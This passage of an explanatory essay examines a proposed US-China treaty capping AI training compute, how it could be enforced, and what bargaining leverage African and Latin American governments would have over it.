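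A vote on the council would be the hardest term to win. Scher and colleagues want to keep the number of countries that must agree to changes small, so that the council can respond quickly. They would consider adding states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, might therefore be added long before Nigeria. One seat each for Africa and Latin America would slow decisions only slightly, although each region would first have to agree on who would fill its seat.

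### Would an American and Chinese deal be enough?

Scher and colleagues argue that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring nearly every other country into their treaty. The coalition would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would turn to sanctions if that failed. They don't think the two countries could ignore everyone else, because without global enforcement the next-best developer might catch up with today's frontier in a couple of years.

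That developer would probably not be African or Latin American. But a company might try to move a banned project to a country outside the treaty, and how easily it could hide the project there depends on the cap. At the speed assumed earlier, reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s. They would draw 41 megawatts before cooling, more than all of East Africa's data centres used in 2025. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in the same time takes about 320 H100s, which would draw 0.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary warehouse.

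The United States and China could therefore enforce a high cap with little help from these governments. A low cap would need much more cooperation. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and domestic police to help find chips. Sanctions might force a government to sign, but they are less likely to make its police search hard for a few hundred chips.

African and Latin American governments have other sources of leverage, but most are weaker than they look. Their 87 votes could block or shape a UN General Assembly resolution, though votes alone can't bind a great power. In 2017, 122 countries, including most of those in Africa and Latin America, voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

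Land and electricity give governments bargaining power when companies are desperate to build data centres. Argentina has an advantage in this, while Kenya has too little spare electricity to gain much influence. A treaty that restricted chip production would reduce demand for new data centres, so these governments would do better to bargain before the limit took effect.

Minerals give a few countries power over prices. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it suspended exports and then replaced the ban with quotas. But most cobalt goes into batteries and metal alloys. Chipmakers need little of any one mineral compared with other industries and could afford to outbid them. An export ban would therefore probably hurt carmakers long before it hurt Nvidia.

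Under an American-led agreement such as Chips for Peace, these governments' best leverage may be the ability to buy from a rival supplier. If Washington asked too much, Brazil could buy more from Huawei, though Chinese companies have far less computing power to offer. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the rivalry between the United States and China already strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. But if the two countries agreed on a limit and enforced it together, they would no longer be rival suppliers, and Brazil would lose this leverage.
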